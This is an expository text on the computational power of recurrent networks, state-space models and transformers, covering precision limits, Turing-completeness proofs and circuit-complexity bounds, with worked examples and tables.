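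*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what these networks can recognise. A Turing machine can simulate such a network by keeping the network's state on its tape, so everything the network recognises is in SPACE(log n), also called L. The paper also gives a network that solves one of the hardest problems in L, which is to decide whether a list of arrows between numbered nodes leads from a start node to a target node. At most one arrow leaves each node, and the list is sorted by the node where each arrow begins. The network can keep the number of the current node in its state and update it whenever it reads an arrow that leaves that node. With the arrows 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, a network that starts at 1 moves to 3, stays there at the second arrow and then moves to 5.

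These networks still cannot recognise marked palindromes, which are also in L. "Hardest" here means that a simple procedure can rewrite any problem in L as a problem about such arrows. The procedure can copy the same graph many times in a row, so that reading the longer input once is like reading the original many times. A network that reads the original input once doesn't have these copies.

### When the state is noisy

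Rounding the same value always gives the same result, so a recurrent network with fixed precision can be described as a finite automaton. Analog hardware instead adds random errors to the state at every step. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998) proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of such noise reduces analog networks to the power of finite automata, if they must answer correctly with a probability clearly above one half. With noise, each state leads to a distribution of possible states. Two states that are very close together lead to almost the same distribution, and no later step can reliably separate them, so a bounded state space can hold only finitely many distinguishable memories. Stacks stored in the digits of a fraction are lost first, because their deep symbols barely change its value.

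How many regular languages a network can still recognise depends on the kind of noise. If every error stays below 0.1, a network of on-off neurons can push each value back to 0 or 1 before the errors add up, so it can simulate any finite automaton. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a large error occurs sooner or later. Maass and Eduardo Sontag (1999) proved that under noise of this kind the networks recognise only languages in which, for strings beyond some length, the answer depends on a fixed number of final symbols. Such networks can recognise strings that end in ab, but not strings that contain an a or have an even number of 1s.

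Suppose a neuron stores the parity of the input as a sign, and noise flips the sign with probability 1% at each step. After $n$ steps, the sign is correct with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(0.98)^n$, which is 91% after ten steps and 57% after a hundred. Copying the bit to many neurons and taking a majority vote slows the decay but can't stop it, because there is always some chance that the noise changes most of the copies at once. Digital computers avoid the problem by making such errors extremely rare, so the number of bits is the limit that matters for a network running on one.

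### Linear recurrent layers and state-space models

Most recurrent language models of recent years update their state by a linear rule,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $B$ may depend on the current symbol. The best-known examples are the state-space models S4 and Mamba. They apply nonlinear functions only between layers and not from one step to the next, which makes them much faster to train. After three symbols the state contains the product $A_3A_2A_1$, and a computer can multiply the matrices of a long product in any grouping, first in neighbouring pairs, then in pairs of pairs. With enough processors it needs only about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ symbols. A squashing function between the steps would prevent this regrouping.

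The same property limits what these models can compute. In S4, $A$ is the same for every symbol, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, $A$ is diagonal, so the product reduces to ordinary multiplications of numbers. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute both. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) used this in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* to prove that S4 and Mamba with logarithmic precision recognise only languages in TC0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the bound in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* to numbers whose bit length grows polynomially with the input length.

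Tracking objects gives an example of a regular language that probably lies outside TC0. Given five balls in a row and a list of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5", the task is to say where a particular ball ends up. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can do this. Since there are ten possible swaps, Korsky and Berwick's construction turns the automaton into a network with 1,200 one-bit neurons. But the problem is one of the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth. Complexity theorists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that NC1 is larger than TC0. If they are right, Mamba cannot track five balls over arbitrarily long lists, even with more bits than a nonlinear network needs.

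Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this on a closely related problem, composing the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. A one-layer nonlinear network learned it at every length they tried, while S4, Mamba and a transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. The same was true for a different set of 60 operations that TC0 circuits can handle, so either these three models cannot express everything in TC0 or training fails to find the solution. A single linear layer whose full matrix $A$ depends on the symbol learned both tasks.

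Under fixed precision, Mamba cannot track parity, because all the entries of its matrix $A$ are positive. On an input of only 1s, the model repeats the same update, and its state either settles down or moves steadily in one direction. After enough steps its rounded output stops changing, although the parity of the input flips with each symbol. Sarrof and colleagues prove that models of this type recognise exactly the star-free regular languages, which are those an automaton can recognise without counting in cycles. The set of strings that never contain 000 is star-free, while the set of strings with an even number of 1s is not.

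Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 51 to 100, counting a string as correct only if every prediction was right. With three layers it scored at least 99.8% on all eleven star-free languages, but 16.7% on parity. A linear layer can in principle recognise $a^nb^n$ by setting $A$ to 1 and adding or subtracting one. On this language Mamba scored 100% within the training lengths, at most 21.3% on strings of 51 to 100 symbols and zero on longer strings. They attribute the difference to the size of the numbers, since the star-free solutions keep every value within fixed bounds and counting does not.

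A linear recurrent layer can compute parity if it can multiply its state by a negative number. If the update is $h_t = -h_{t-1} + 1$ on a 1 and $h_t = h_{t-1}$ on a 0, a state that starts at 0 switches between 0 and 1 at every 1. Grazzi and colleagues changed Mamba so that the entries of $A$ could range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. They trained both versions on parity with up to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. The original did no better than guessing, while the best run of the modified version was perfect. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) stresses that the multiplier also has to depend on the symbol, because a constant −1 would flip the state at every position and not just at the 1s. Grazzi and colleagues also prove that linear layers can recognise every regular language with fixed precision if $A$ is a product of enough matrices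 that can each act as a reflection. A reflection can exchange two coordinates of the state, which is the operation needed to swap two balls.

Merrill and colleagues (2026) place all linear recurrent networks, whatever their matrices, in PNC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits that add, subtract and multiply integers and output "yes" if the result is positive. Two recent designs, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can solve some of the hardest problems in this class, such as multiplying a long sequence of 3 × 3 matrices. That problem requires high precision because the entries of the product can grow exponentially.

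| Network | Fixed precision | Logarithmic precision | Polynomial precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network | exactly the regular languages | within L, including some of its hardest problems | within P, including some of its hardest problems |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | only regular languages | within PNC1 | within PNC1, including some of its hardest problems |
| Mamba | exactly the star-free languages | within TC0 | within TC0 |

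TC0 is contained in NC1, NC1 in PNC1, PNC1 in L, and L in P, but nobody has proved that any of these inclusions is strict. The separations between the rows at logarithmic and polynomial precision therefore depend on conjectures, while the limits in the fixed-precision column hold unconditionally.

Merrill and colleagues also trained the networks on graphs of up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 300. On the arrow-following problem, the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a transformer did much worse on the larger graphs. These results agree with the table, but 300 nodes are far too few for the asymptotic limits to apply, so the experiment mainly shows which solutions training finds.

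The nonlinear network is more powerful but slower to compute in parallel. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, a circuit of logarithmic depth has about 16 to 20 layers, up to a constant factor. The best known circuits for the nonlinear network with logarithmic precision have a depth proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input length, which is about 256 to 400. Linear networks need only slightly more depth than transformers, by a factor that Merrill and colleagues give as 3 for these lengths.

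## What changes when a recurrent network gets only one step per input symbol?

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks need unlimited time as well as unlimited precision. In practice, a recurrent network makes one update per input symbol and outputs its answer after the last update. A recurrent language model also outputs one token per update.

A recurrent network limited to one step per symbol keeps some of its power if its numbers can have any number of digits. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with and without this limit. Models without it can output empty tokens, which do not appear in the final text, so they can make any number of updates between two words. They can match the output probabilities of any Turing machine that makes random choices, provided that each symbol the machine outputs determines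 its next move. Without empty tokens, the network can still simulate two-stack machines that output a symbol at every move, which the paper proves are strictly weaker than Turing machines. The paper leaves open whether the network can do more than these two-stack machines.

They consider unlimited precision a more reasonable assumption than unlimited time, since $D$ neurons with 64-bit numbers already have $2^{64D}$ states. But their construction stores each stack in a single neuron, and a 64-bit number can hold at most 26 stack symbols even in base 4.

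### A language that needs more time

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, describe a language that no Turing machine can recognise in real time, however many tapes it has. Each input consists of words of 0s and 1s separated by the letter s. An input belongs to the language if its last word, read backwards, equals one of the earlier words. For example, 110s11s011 belongs because 011 backwards is 110.

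The task is easy with a little more time. After the input ends, a two-tape machine can copy the last word backwards onto its second tape and compare the copy with each earlier word in turn, in time proportional to the length of the string.

In real time, the machine finds out which word is last only when it has to answer, so it must be ready to compare any word with all the earlier ones. Hartmanis and Stearns count how many situations it can distinguish. In $i$ steps, a tape head can reach only the cells within distance $i$, so for a machine with $d$ states, $m$ tapes and $k$ tape symbols, at most $d \cdot k^{(2i+1)m}$ different situations can affect the next $i$ steps. But there are $2^{i-1}$ words of length $i-1$, so the string may already have contained any of $2^{2^{i-1}}$ sets of such words. The machine has to distinguish all these sets, because the next $i$ symbols could be an s followed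 by the reverse of a word that is in one set and not in another.

With ten states, two tapes, four tape symbols and $i = 7$, the machine can distinguish about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ situations, but there are $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of six-symbol words, so it must make a mistake. A larger machine, or one that takes several steps per symbol, also makes mistakes, but its first one comes on slightly longer words.

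A similar count applies to Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, even if their numbers have unlimited digits. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most 8. One update then enlarges the difference between two network states by a factor of at most 8, because the input adds the same amount to both and $\sigma$ never increases a difference. If the network answers with a 0 or a 1, two states that differ by less than $8^{-i}$ in every neuron must lead to the same answer $i$ steps later. A network of ten neurons can therefore distinguish only about $8^{10i}$ states within $i$ steps. For $i = 10$ that is about $2^{300}$ states, fewer than the $2^{512}$ sets of nine-symbol words. More digits don't help, because the later ones can't affect the answer within $i$ steps.

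### Memory that grows with the computation

A network whose numbers have a fixed size needs another place to store its tape. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) adds two stacks of neurons, called growing memory modules, one for the tape to the left of the head and one for the tape to the right. Each neuron holds at most $p$ tape symbols, for a fixed $p \geq 2$. The network keeps the symbols nearest the head in its own neurons and moves the others to and from the stacks in blocks of $p$.

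Suppose $p$ is 3 and the tape contains the symbols 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 5, 3, 7, starting under the head and going left. The network holds the first two as the base-8 fraction $\frac{3}{8} + \frac{5}{64}$. The left stack has two neurons, with the block 7, 3, 5 on top and the block 5, 3, 7 below it. If the head moves two cells left, the network runs out of symbols on that side, so it takes the top block from the stack. If the head moves right, the network gains symbols on the left, and when it has four it pushes the three farthest from the head onto the stack as one new neuron. Since only the top of each stack ever changes, a step takes the same amount of computation however long the tape is.

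For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Gamma|$ tape symbols, the network has

$$2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 19$$

neurons. Chung and Siegelmann apply this to a universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols and get $8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54$. If the network may store the tape in digits, as in the 1992 construction, 5 replaces 19 in the formula and 40 neurons are enough. The other fourteen count the symbols near the head and move blocks to and from the stacks.

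The network takes three steps for each step of the machine it simulates, so a network built for a particular machine needs $3T$ steps to simulate a run of $T$ steps. The 54-neuron network can run any program, but much more slowly, because it simulates a small universal machine that takes on the order of $T^6$ steps to imitate $T$ steps of another machine. When $T$ is 1,000, that is on the order of $10^{18}$ steps.

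A third option is to add ordinary neurons as the tape gets longer. Chung and Siegelmann conclude that a Turing-complete recurrent network has to keep its tape in one of three places:

| Where the tape is | Precision | Neurons | Steps to simulate any machine that runs for $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the digits of two neurons | unbounded | 40 | order of $T^6$ |
| two growing stacks | fixed | 54, not counting the stacks | order of $T^6$ |
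| additional ordinary neurons | fixed | grows with the tape | order of $T \log T$ |

The last network is faster only because it uses a more efficient universal machine with several tapes. According to Chung and Siegelmann's *Supplementary for Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), running the 6-state machine on a tape of $F$ cells without growing stacks takes $10\lceil F/p \rceil + 46$ neurons. A 32-bit number holds eight base-8 digits ($p = 8$), so a tape of 1,000 cells takes 1,296 neurons.

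A fixed-precision network with growing stacks is Turing-complete, but only if it also has unlimited time. Chung and Siegelmann's network starts with the input already on its tape and runs until the Turing machine it simulates halts. If it had to answer at the last input symbol, it could reach only a limited number of blocks in the last few steps, so it could not recognise Hartmanis and Stearns's language. Chung and Siegelmann did not train their network, and the usual training method does not work on it directly because pushing and popping are all-or-nothing.

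### Stacks that follow many runs at once

Researchers have also built stacks that networks can learn to use. DuSell and Chiang (2022), in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, connect an LSTM to a stack that follows many possible computations at once. This helps with palindromes that have no marked midpoint, such as abba. A nondeterministic machine has one run for every possible midpoint and accepts if any run succeeds. On abba, only the run that starts comparing after ab succeeds.

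At each symbol, the LSTM assigns a weight to every possible stack move, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its moves. The stack then returns the share of the total weight that belongs to runs ending in each combination of state and top symbol. DuSell and Chiang prove that such a network can recognise every context-free language with one update per symbol and one more for the end of the string. It can also recognise the intersection of any finite number of context-free languages, such as $a^nb^nc^n$, which is the intersection of $a^nb^nc^*$ and $a^*b^nc^n$.

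No tape machine can recognise Hartmanis and Stearns's language in real time, but this network can recognise it with one update per symbol because the language is context-free. The two theorems are compatible because the network's updates take longer as the string goes on. To follow all the runs, the stack keeps a table with entries for pairs of positions, and the work for one symbol grows roughly with the square of its position. The total work for a string of length $n$ is on the order of $n^3$, or about a million operations per symbol when $n$ is 1,000.

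The proof also requires more than fixed precision. If every symbol allows two possible moves, $n$ symbols give $2^n$ runs, and a single accepting run may have a share of only $2^{-n}$, which the network must distinguish from 0. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is $2^{-149}$. A table that recorded only whether a run exists would avoid this problem, since each entry would need one bit, but the table would still have to grow with the input.

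In DuSell and Chiang's experiments, extra time made some languages easier to learn. They trained LSTMs with different kinds of stack on strings of 40 to 80 symbols. An LSTM with three ordinary stacks learned the pattern of a word, its reverse, then the word again, with markers in between, but did not learn the pattern without the reversed copy. DuSell and Chiang explain that the reversed copy gives the network time to move symbols from one stack to another. Only the LSTM with a nondeterministic stack learned both patterns, and no network learned to recognise a word followed by its copy with no marker between them.

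### Neural Turing machines

The neural Turing machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a network that reads from and writes to a bank of memory slots. Despite the name, it is not Turing-complete, because the number of slots is fixed. A bank of 128 slots with twenty 32-bit numbers each holds 81,920 bits, so the network and its memory have a finite number of states. DuSell and Chiang conclude that with finite precision it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. *Neural Computers* applies the same reasoning to the neural Turing machine's successor, the differentiable neural computer.

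Chung and Siegelmann say both designs can simulate Turing machines with a bounded tape. This is consistent with DuSell and Chiang's conclusion, because a Turing machine with a fixed number of tape cells is also a finite automaton. A bank that gained slots as the input got longer could do more.

### Claims of Turing-completeness in real time

Two papers from 2023 claim that a small number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine in real time. One of them, *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism of the Neural State Turing Machine* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023), claims this for 13 neurons with bounded weights and finite precision. Taken literally, the claim is false. Thirteen 32-bit neurons hold 416 bits, so the network would confuse some marked palindromes with other strings once the first half had 417 symbols.

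The construction in the proof is much larger than 13 neurons. It represents the Turing machine's configuration by a tensor, an array of numbers with four indices. The entry with indices $i, j, k, l$ is 1 if cell $i$ contains symbol $j$, the machine is in state $k$ and the head is over cell $l$. Each entry needs only one bit, but $i$ and $l$ each run over every tape cell. For a machine with 6 ordinary states, a halting state, 4 symbols and 1,000 cells, the tensor has $1{,}000 \times 4 \times 7 \times 1{,}000$ entries, or 28 million. If the head moves to cell 1,001, the tensor has to grow. The weights that update it also grow, because they have eight indices, four for the old entry and four for the new one.

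The network therefore stores the unbounded tape by adding neurons, and their number increases with the square of the tape's length. The figure of 13 seems to come from the 6 control states of the small universal machine plus neurons for the halting state and a second tensor, and it leaves out the neurons for tape positions. Mali and colleagues also describe a 6-neuron version that keeps the tape symbols in neurons of unbounded precision. They write that adding a halting state makes bounded precision possible, but one more control state cannot store a tape.

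"Real time" in this paper means one network step per machine step, as in Siegelmann's dissertation. The 13-neuron theorem allows even more time, on the order of $T^6$ steps, because it uses the same universal machine as Chung and Siegelmann's network. Mali and colleagues also claim that 12 neurons without any recurrence can simulate every Turing machine. This cannot be right either, because a network of fixed size without recurrence performs a fixed number of operations, while a Turing machine may run for any number of steps.

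They also trained an eight-neuron version to recognise balanced brackets of four types, on strings of up to 52 symbols. It classified 99.4% of strings of 500 to 1,000 symbols correctly, compared with 65% for a neural Turing machine and 35.5% for an LSTM. This is impressive generalisation, but a finite automaton could do the same, because a random balanced string of 1,000 brackets is typically only about 40 levels deep, and eight 32-bit neurons have enough bits to record 128 open brackets of four types.

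*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar claim for 11 neurons, but with unbounded precision. A second-order network multiplies pairs of values before it applies its weights. The number 11 comes from the universal machine's 4 symbols and 6 states, plus one. But the proof indexes every neuron by tape cell, so it needs 11 neurons per cell, or 11,000 for a tape of 1,000 cells. The construction does not use unbounded precision, because the neurons' values are close to 0 or 1.

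This network is a row of cells that update together. Each neuron depends only on its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and every cell uses the same weights, so the network is a one-dimensional cellular automaton. Such an automaton can simulate a Turing machine, and cells can be added without new weights. The second-order network is therefore a better candidate for Turing-completeness at fixed precision than the neural state Turing machine, if the number of neurons can increase.

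A one-dimensional cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that update in parallel, cannot recognise every computable language in real time. If it must answer after $n$ steps on an input of $n$ symbols, only a number of cells proportional to $n$ can affect the answer. A Turing machine can imitate it in about $n^2$ steps by updating those cells one after another, and some computable languages take a Turing machine longer than that. *Languages not recognizable in real time by one-dimensional cellular automata* (2008) is about specific languages that these automata cannot recognise in real time.

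For a fixed number of neurons with bounded precision, Mali and colleagues prove only that $n + 1$ second-order neurons can simulate any finite automaton with $n$ states. An automaton with 100 states and 70 input symbols takes 101 of these neurons, while Korsky and Berwick's construction uses 7,000. The second-order network needs fewer neurons because its weight arrays are larger, with a weight for every combination of old state, input symbol and new state, about 700,000 in total.

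## How do the classic proofs make a transformer simulate a Turing machine?

Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks overwrite their state at every step, so they have to encode the whole tape in it. A transformer's earlier outputs stay in the sequence, where attention can read them. The transformer can therefore output a history of the machine's steps and work out from it what each cell contains, without storing the tape itself.

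Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published the first proof of this kind in 2019, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) gave a fuller version in *Attention is Turing Complete*. Both use the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the input in one pass and a decoder then produces outputs one at a time, attending to its own earlier outputs and to the encoder's vectors. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough to simulate any Turing machine. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, each vector has $2|Q| + 4|\Sigma| + 11$ numbers.

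### A history instead of a tape

Output number $i$ describes the machine at step $i$. It contains the state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the last move. It doesn't contain the head's position or the tape, so the network has to reconstruct both every time. (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in the lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines*, use a simplified decoder-only version whose outputs contain the symbol written instead of the symbol read.)

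A small Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how this works. It starts on the blank cell to the left of the input, moves right to the end of the number, and then moves left, turning 1s into 0s until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it replaces with a 1.

| State | Symbol read | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | blank | read | blank | right |
| read | 0 or 1 | read | the same symbol | right |
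| read | blank | carry | blank | left |
| carry | 1 | carry | 0 | left |
| carry | 0 or blank | done | 1 | right |

On the input 1, the machine finishes after five moves:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | blank | blank | +1 |
| 1 | read | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | read | 2 | blank | blank | −1 |
| 3 | carry | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | carry | 0 | blank | 1 | +1 |
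| 5 | done | 1 | 0 | | |

Cells 0 and 1 now contain 10, which is two in binary. The machine has four states and three symbols, so the transformer that simulates it uses vectors of 31 numbers.

### Computing one output

Suppose the transformer has produced the outputs for steps 0 to 4. To produce the output for step 5, it needs the Turing machine's new state, the new position of the tape head and the symbol in that cell.

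The first decoder layer applies the transition table. It has one neuron for each of the twelve state-symbol pairs and detects the right pair as Siegelmann and Sontag's networks do, by adding two bits and subtracting 1. For step 4, the pair is "carry" and "blank", so the new state is "done", the machine writes a 1, and the head moves right. The layer does this at every position, so each earlier step now also has its written symbol and its move attached.

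The second layer finds the head. Its position is the sum of all moves so far, but attention computes averages. The layer gives every position the same score, so all five moves get equal weight:

$$\frac{1 + 1 - 1 - 1 + 1}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The next cell is therefore cell 1, but the network has this number only as $1/5$. A feed-forward layer can't exactly multiply two of its inputs, so the proof leaves the division in place and ensures that the later computation still works. The layer that produced $1/5$ also averages the moves before the current one, which gives the current step's cell, again divided by the number of positions.

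The third layer looks for the last step at which the head was on cell 1. Write $c_j$ for the head's cell at step $j$, and $i$ for the current step, here 4. Each position offers a key, and the current position sends out a query. With $u = 1/(i+1)$ and $v = 1/(j+1)$, they are

$$\text{query} = \left(u\,c_{i+1},\ u,\ \tfrac{1}{3}u^2\right) \qquad \text{key} = \left(v,\ -v\,c_j,\ v^2\right)$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives

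$$\chi_j = uv\left(c_{i+1} - c_j + \tfrac{1}{3}uv\right).$$

The attention score is $-|\chi_j|$, so the position with the value closest to zero wins.

| Earlier step $j$ | Cell | Symbol written | $\chi_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | 0.2133 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | blank | −0.0652 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.0405 |

If the head was on the right cell at step $j$, then $c_{i+1} - c_j$ is zero and only the small last term remains. Pérez and colleagues prove that the network always picks such a step over a step on any other cell. The small term gets smaller as $j$ grows, so among several visits to the same cell the network picks the latest one. Here it copies the 0 that the machine wrote at step 3 instead of the older 1 from step 1. The new output is "done", 0, +1.

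When the head reaches a cell for the first time, as at step 2, no earlier step matches. The formula then selects the most recent step, because a new cell always lies to the right of all the cells visited before. That step can't be a real match, since the head moves at every step, so the network can detect this case and fill in a blank.

The decoder gets the input from the encoder. Pérez and colleagues assume that the machine first reads its whole input in order, one symbol per step, so it reads input symbol $i + 1$ at step $i + 1$. The first decoder layer scores each input position by how close it is to $i + 1$, then copies the symbol and position number of the closest one. If the position number equals $i + 1$, the machine is still reading its input, and the network uses that symbol. Otherwise it uses the result of the third layer. In the example, only the symbol at step 1 comes from the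 encoder.

### What the proof needs

| Requirement | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, with the score $-\lvert\chi\rvert$ | fetching input symbols and finding the last visit to a cell |
| A positional encoding with the entries 1, $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ | $i$ for fetching input symbols, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ for finding the last visit |
| Exact fractions | $c_{i+1} - c_j$ must come out as exactly zero |
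| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | carrying the state and symbols from layer to layer |
| The whole history | adding up the moves and finding the last visit |
| One output per machine step | recording the history |

Pérez and colleagues also require that a Turing machine be able to compute the positional encoding in polynomial time. Otherwise the encoding could contain the answers to undecidable problems, as the real weights in Siegelmann's networks can.

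Hard attention divides the weight equally among tied positions. For scores of 0, 1 and 1, Chiang and colleagues give weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 with hard attention and 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42 with softmax. The second layer would also work with softmax, because all its scores are equal, but the third layer would not. On the five scores in the example, softmax gives step 3 a weight of 21.3%, step 1 a weight of 21.2%, and the other three steps between 17% and 20% each, so the output blends everything the machine has written. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would make the weights sharper, but no constant is large enough for arbitrarily long computations. By step 1,000, the scores of the two latest visits to a cell can differ by as little as $10^{-15}$. Pérez and colleagues call hard attention fundamental to their proof and leave open what happens with softmax.

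If the decoder could attend only to its last four outputs, it would sum the moves +1, −1, −1 and +1 and place the head on cell 0 instead of cell 1. A longer window would only delay the error. The last write to a cell may also be any number of steps back. For example, when the example machine returns to cell 0 at step 4, the decoder needs the output of step 0.

The number of outputs can be far larger than the length of the input or the answer. A machine that runs for a million steps on ten symbols requires a million outputs. Each output attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention layers compare about 500 billion pairs of positions. If the machine never halts, the transformer never produces an output with a final state. The construction also doesn't work for a transformer that has to answer immediately.

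### Where the position code fails

The outputs need little precision, because there are only finitely many possible outputs. Positions need more, but a machine that runs for $T(n)$ steps never gets beyond cell $T(n)$, so Pérez and colleagues conclude that on the order of $\log T(n)$ bits per number are enough. A transformer with that precision and $T(n)$ outputs can solve any problem in TIME($T(n)$). The proof therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the computation, but not unbounded precision in the way that Siegelmann and Sontag's proof does.

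As $i$ grows, $1/i$ and $1/(i+1)$ get closer together, and eventually a fixed number of bits can't distinguish them. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant bits, so between 1/256 and 1/128 it can represent only multiples of 1/32,768. In these units, 1/190 is 172.46 and 1/191 is 171.56. Both round to 172, so positions 190 and 191 have the same stored value of $1/i$. Near position 1,000, seven or eight neighbouring positions share each value.

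The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits, and the first two positions where $1/i$ rounds to the same value are 11,864,338 and 11,864,339. As a rule of thumb, with $p$ significant bits the values start to coincide soon after position $2^{p - 1/2}$, which is about 181 for bfloat16 and 11.9 million for 32-bit numbers.

The search for the last visit breaks down much earlier, because it depends on two products cancelling exactly. Suppose the head is on cell 3 at steps 5 and 7 and next returns there at step 13. The network should find step 7. Now round every number in the queries and keys to bfloat16 and compute the scores without any further error:

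| Earlier visit | Exact $\lvert\chi\rvert$ | $\lvert\chi\rvert$ with bfloat16 queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| step 5 | 0.0000548 | 0.0000330 |
| step 7 | 0.0000308 | 0.0000913 |

The network picks step 5 and reads a symbol that the machine may have overwritten. For step 7, the products $\frac{3}{13} \cdot \frac{1}{8}$ and $\frac{1}{13} \cdot \frac{3}{8}$ should cancel, but after rounding they differ by 0.000122, four times the term meant to break ties. In 32-bit numbers, the same error would appear after roughly 300 steps for a head about 100 cells from the start, long before $1/i$ and $1/(i+1)$ coincide at around 12 million steps. A different way of encoding positions could last longer on the same hardware.

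Pérez and colleagues also prove that no choice of weights makes this kind of transformer Turing-complete at fixed precision. Without positional encodings, its attention to the input depends only on the proportions of the symbols. It can check whether a string has more a's than b's by averaging +1 for each a and −1 for each b, but it can't check whether the number of a's is even, because it can't distinguish aabb from aaabbb. Under fixed precision, the positional encoding has only finitely many values, so in a long enough input some positions must share one. Swapping the symbols at two such positions doesn't change the network's output. In a long enough marked palindrome, two positions in the first half share a value, and if they contain different symbols, swapping them destroys the palindrome but leaves the output the same.

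This argument relies on an encoder that attends to its whole input and gets information about order only from the positional encoding. In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, which provides some information about order, so the argument doesn't settle whether other transformers can be Turing-complete at fixed precision.

### Simulating a recurrent network

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020) gave a shorter proof in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and Its Implications in Sequence Modeling*. Their transformer simulates a recurrent network of the kind that Siegelmann and Sontag had proved Turing-complete. The decoder's latest output is the recurrent network's state vector. Attention to the encoder fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward layer applies the recurrent update to the state and the symbol. The decoder doesn't have to search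 its earlier outputs, since the latest one contains the whole state.

But the tape is then back in the digits of the state, so a million cells again take about two million bits. In a million-step computation, positions take only 20 bits, and the fractions in the construction of Pérez and colleagues take a small multiple of that. Storing the tape in the state also requires the decoder to feed its output vector back to itself with every digit intact. A language model feeds back only a token from a finite vocabulary, which would erase the tape. The 2021 version of the proof by Pérez and colleagues meets this restriction by requiring every output to come from a finite alphabet.

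Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that a transformer without positional encoding is Turing-complete if each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. This restriction makes positions distinguishable. For example, if a value is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, its average over the first $i$ positions is $1/i$.

They also determined whether residual connections are necessary, which Pérez and colleagues had left open. Most are not, but the one around the decoder's attention to the encoder is. Without it, the decoder passes on only an average of the encoder's vectors. If the input is a single symbol, there is only one vector to average, so every output is the same and the network can't carry out a multi-step computation.

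## What can a transformer compute in a single pass, without intermediate steps?

The transformers of Pérez and colleagues produce one output for every step of the Turing machine they simulate. A transformer that must answer with its first output gets only one pass through its layers. A model with 80 layers uses the same 80 layers on a prompt of ten tokens and one of a million. The longer prompt takes far more arithmetic, because each position attends to all the earlier ones, but each layer can process all positions in parallel. If adding many numbers counts as one operation, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another is the same length for both prompts.

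Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They suspect that any other architecture that is as easy to run in parallel has similar limits.

### How a circuit carries out attention

The proof replaces each part of a transformer layer with a circuit of fixed depth. With logarithmic precision, the vector at each position has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A function of so few bits has a table of values of polynomial size, which a circuit can encode with one AND gate for each possible input pattern and one OR gate for each output bit. The OR gate joins the patterns that make its bit 1. For example, a circuit that checks whether exactly one of two bits is 1 has AND gates for the patterns 01 and 10 and an OR gate that joins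 them. Including the NOT gates, every such circuit has depth 3.

With 1,024 tokens and 20 bits per vector, a pair of vectors has 40 bits, so its table has $2^{40}$ rows, or about a trillion. That is $n^4$ for $n$ tokens, which TC0 allows because its definition only requires the number of gates to grow polynomially.

One transformer layer then takes five steps, where $D$ is the depth of a circuit that adds $n$ numbers:

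| Step | Circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the attention score for every pair of positions, including softmax's exponential | one table per pair | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each position | majority gates | $D$ |
| Divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the other position's vector | one table per pair | 3 |
| Add up these products for each position | majority gates | $D$ |
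| Apply the feed-forward network | one table per position | 3 |

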